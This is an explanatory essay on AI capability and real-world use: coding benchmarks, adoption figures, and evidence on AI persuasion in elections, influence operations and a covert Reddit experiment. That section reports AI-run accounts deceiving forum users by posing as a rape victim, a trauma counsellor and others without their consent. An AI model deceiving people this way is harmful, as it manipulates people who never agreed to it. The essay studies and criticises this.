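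Many of the models' failures involve things the request doesn't mention. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of a program when a neighbouring part has the same bug, and a careful programmer would fix both. This kind of thoroughness separates models that looked similar before. Opus 5.5 led the open-weight model Kimi K3 by about 10 points on the previous version of the test and leads it by about 28 on the new one.

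AI has done some very large programming jobs in real use. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner, who created the programming tool Bun, described how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. According to Engineer's Codex, in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), one engineer did most of the work with a team's support. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

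These successes are compatible with a score of 49.1% because a rewrite is unusually easy to check. The old program already does what the new one should do, so engineers can run both on the same input and compare the results. The old program also settles most questions about what the user wants. A small change to a project still under development may therefore be harder to get right than a translation of half a million lines of code.

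The percentages from these tests count different things and don't form a ranking.

| Test | Standard of comparison | Best result | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A professional's work, compared blind | About 74% | Comparisons won or tied |
| Remote Labor Index | A paid freelancer's work | 15.8% | Projects at least as good |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Maintainers' criteria | 49.1% | Average mark, with zero for any blocker |
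| Epoch AI's own tasks | Requirements for an employee | 65% | Requirements met |

### What people use AI for

Businesses have adopted AI most readily for programming. A quarter of American businesses use AI, but among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In the first edition of the Anthropic Economic Index (February 2025), which sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of work they involve, computing and mathematical tasks made up about 37% of conversations, though those occupations employ only about 3% of American workers.

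ChatGPT's users have broader interests than Claude's. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and programming only about 4% of messages. Claude attracts programmers, so its figures overstate programming's share of all AI use. ChatGPT's figures leave out the programming tools that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

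Some of the most used skills are ones that a computer can't check. An email has no answer key, but the person who asked for it knows what it should say and can read it in half a minute. People seem to use AI most where checking is easy for them, whether a program does it or they do it themselves. Advice is the exception. Someone who asks about a medical symptom often can't check the answer but asks anyway because a doctor costs more or isn't available.

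Heavy use of AI doesn't necessarily transform an economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 signs of transformation, and as of May, seven of them showed no transformation. The researchers also found that employment trends in an occupation were correlated with how much people used AI to automate tasks, but not with how much they used it to assist their own work. This doesn't establish cause, but it suggests that counting users is a poor way to tell whether AI has replaced a skill.

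### Why use can lag behind ability

Suppose a task takes a professional w hours, checking an AI's attempt takes v hours, and the attempt is acceptable with probability q. If it isn't, the professional starts again. Using the AI takes v + (1 − q) × w hours on average, which is less than w only when

q > v / w.

Suppose an AI succeeds at a 25-hour freelance project 15.8% of the time. If checking its work takes five hours, it would need to succeed more than 20% of the time to save time, so using it adds about an hour on average. If checking takes one hour, a success rate above 4% is enough, and using it saves about three hours on average. A client would sensibly use the same AI only in the second case.

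The formula assumes that the check catches every fault and that a failed attempt is worthless. In practice, a professional can often repair a failed attempt, but the check misses some faults, and someone is then responsible for them. A lawyer who files a document with invented cases can't blame the software, and a company that operates driverless cars is responsible for crashes. Liability therefore delays use most where mistakes are expensive and hard to detect, even if AI makes fewer of them than people do.

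Missing context has a similar effect. An employee knows which client dislikes long reports and why the last attempt at a project failed. Writing this down for a model takes time, and people often don't realise they know it until the model gets it wrong. Better models can infer more from files and past messages, but some information exists only in colleagues' heads.

Jobs also include work that no computer test covers. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, argues that the newest models are close to general intelligence, which he defines as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But he points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that this definition leaves out dealing with other people and the physical world, and that in most jobs using a computer is one task among many.

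Despite these delays, programming leads in both tests and business use, and work that depends on unstated preferences comes late in both. Persuasion's place in the order differs between tests and use.

### Persuasion in elections and influence campaigns

AI out-argued champion debaters in typed conversations with paid participants. In another study, AI models talked with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in 2024 and 2025, and the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. The economist Karthik Tadepalli looked for similar effects outside studies and found no sign of them (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026).

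His main case is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence about AI's ability to persuade. People may have chosen the message of an AI-generated advertisement and used AI only to make the pictures, and an advertisement can't answer a viewer's objections. A polling error of four points would also hide a fairly large effect. The Republicans might have lost by even more without the advertisements, and there is no comparison group to test this.

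A few campaigns used AI chatbots to canvass voters by text message, which is much closer to what the experiments tested. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the voters contacted replied, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 conversations of that length.

Tadepalli takes these figures as a sign of weakness. Very few people replied, but the chatbot held some people's attention well once they did. An hour is far longer than the nine-minute conversations that shifted political opinions in the 2025 experiments, even allowing for long pauses between texts. Judging the 1.7% would also require knowing how many voters reply to texts from human volunteers, which Tadepalli doesn't report.

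Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, reaches a similar view in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them in conversation, and that changing a settled view is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. A chatbot's replies cost almost nothing, so most of the remaining cost must come from finding people who will listen, and cheaper conversation alone can't reduce it much further.

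Tadepalli adds that participants in experiments treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default, while a voter who gets an unexpected text has reason to be suspicious. He also suspects that people who volunteer for such studies don't hold their beliefs very strongly. That may be true of some, but in the contest with debaters, AI's lead was largest among participants most opposed to the policy.

Covert influence campaigns should be a good place to look for persuasive AI, because the people who run them have few scruples. In OpenAI's first report on these campaigns, in 2024, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Several used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts to create the appearance of engagement.

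OpenAI's October 2026 report, summarised in The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes more success. Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently didn't know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

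In both campaigns, the material spread when it reached people through a source they already trusted, such as a research centre or a news outlet. An official denial shows that a claim reached many people, but not that they believed it. Because human operators set up the front organisations, these cases are better evidence of what AI adds to an influence campaign than of how persuasive AI is by itself.

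### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on people who did not know they were in an experiment. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used AI-run accounts to comment on 1,061 posts. *Can AI Change Your View?*, their extended abstract, describes the method and results.

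For each post, AI models wrote 16 possible replies. An AI judge compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winning reply after a delay of at least ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system.

| Version | Replies that won a delta | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the post and a profile of its author | 18.0% | 99th | 98th |
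| Saw only the post | 16.8% | 98th | 96th |
| Trained to imitate earlier replies that had won deltas | 9.0% | 88th | 75th |
| Human users | 2.7% | – | – |

The experts were regular users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. For the profile, another model guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The profile made no clear difference, which fits the small effect of personal information in the political experiments.

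The version trained on successful arguments did worst, though it should have done best if training pressure simply added skill. It learned by imitating human-written examples rather than by reward, so it may have copied the writers' weaknesses along with their style. The comparison is also imperfect because this version used only GPT-4o, whereas the others drew on three models.

The results leave out 583 posts that were later deleted, more than half of the total. If authors were more likely to delete posts after an unconvincing exchange, the success rates are too high. The human average includes careless replies, so the comparison with experts is more informative. A delta can also mark a small concession on one point.

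The study had serious ethical failings that also affect what its results mean. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. According to Linch, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A researcher reviewed every comment to keep out anything harmful or unethical, according to the extended abstract, so either the review failed or the researchers thought such lies acceptable. They had their university's ethics approval and planned to tell the forum afterwards, but they abandoned the study after a backlash.

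A false personal story may persuade people when the argument alone would not. Some of AI's success could therefore come from telling lies that most human users wouldn't tell. Linch thinks this makes the experiment more realistic, since people who use AI to manipulate others will lie too. That is a fair point about the danger, but a comparison of skill would have required human persuaders who were equally free to invent a life story.

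Even so, these were unpaid people discussing opinions they had chosen to post, and models from 2024 did better than nearly all the experienced human users. The experiment undermines the claim that AI persuades only in artificial conditions. It also fits Simon's argument, because people on this forum ask to hear the other side, so the AI did not have to win their attention.

### Does a missing effect mean a missing ability?

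Linch estimates, with moderate uncertainty, that current AI is between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, well below what the experiments suggest. The estimate rests more on AI's apparently small effect in the world than on the experiments. Tadepalli connects persuasion to a broader question for developers, which is whether progress on checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that are hard to grade. Persuasion is one of the few hard-to-grade tasks where researchers can compare test results with real-world events.

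The comparison works only if a more persuasive AI would have had a visible effect. Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts a million voters, and some of those who reply change their vote.

| Voters who reply | Repliers who change their vote | Votes changed | Share of all voters texted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2% | 340 | 0.03% |
| 1.7% | 10% | 1,700 | 0.17% |
| 50% | 2% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 50,000 | 5% |

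Only the 1.7% is a real figure. With so few replies, a chatbot that is five times as persuasive would change the result by about a tenth of a percentage point more, too little for any poll to detect. Election results therefore can't show whether a chatbot is a mediocre persuader or a superb one until many more people reply.

Weak reach is the best-supported explanation. It accounts for the election texts and the ignored social media comments, as well as the success on Reddit. Limited use probably contributes too, since only a few campaigns tried chatbots and most of the known spending went on advertisements. Many of those campaigns may also have used ordinary instructions, while the experimenters had tested which instructions persuade best.

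A third possibility is that AI persuasion works and nobody notices. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it finds, and clumsy ones are easier to find. In Zurich's four-month experiment, no user suggested that AI had written the comments. But hidden success would fit any lack of results, so we shouldn't accept it without other evidence. The experiment shows that covert persuasion can go unnoticed on one forum, which is far from showing that AI has secretly changed millions of votes.

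Much of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion, so both sides can be right. Linch includes attracting attention, building relationships and even inventing ideologies. By that standard, failing to get a reply is a failure of persuasion, and a low estimate is reasonable. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI persuades people who are already listening, and it beat the experts they tested.

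Training AI to get attention might also be easier than the present results suggest. A campaign finds out within a day whether a voter answered a text, and clicks and replies on a social network can be counted within minutes. This feedback is also inexpensive to collect, so a developer who optimised opening messages for replies would have far more of it than one who optimised for lasting changes of belief. Competition would limit the gain, since voters who receive ten well-crafted messages a day may stop reading any of them.

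### People who already listen to AI

The attention problem hardly applies to an AI that people open by choice, and some ChatGPT users have become attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published that October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people.

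A person can be attached to a chatbot and still ignore its advice. But attached users already give an AI time and trust that voters don't give a campaign's text message. If AI does strongly influence what people believe, it is more likely to do so among these users than among voters who never reply.

Such influence would be hard to see from outside. It would have no fixed target and no set date, like an election, for measuring its effects, which could build up over months of conversation about a user's marriage, health or politics. An AI company could measure it by randomly giving similar users slightly different versions of a model and asking them later about their views and decisions. Outsiders can't run this experiment because they don't have the conversations and can't control which version each person gets.
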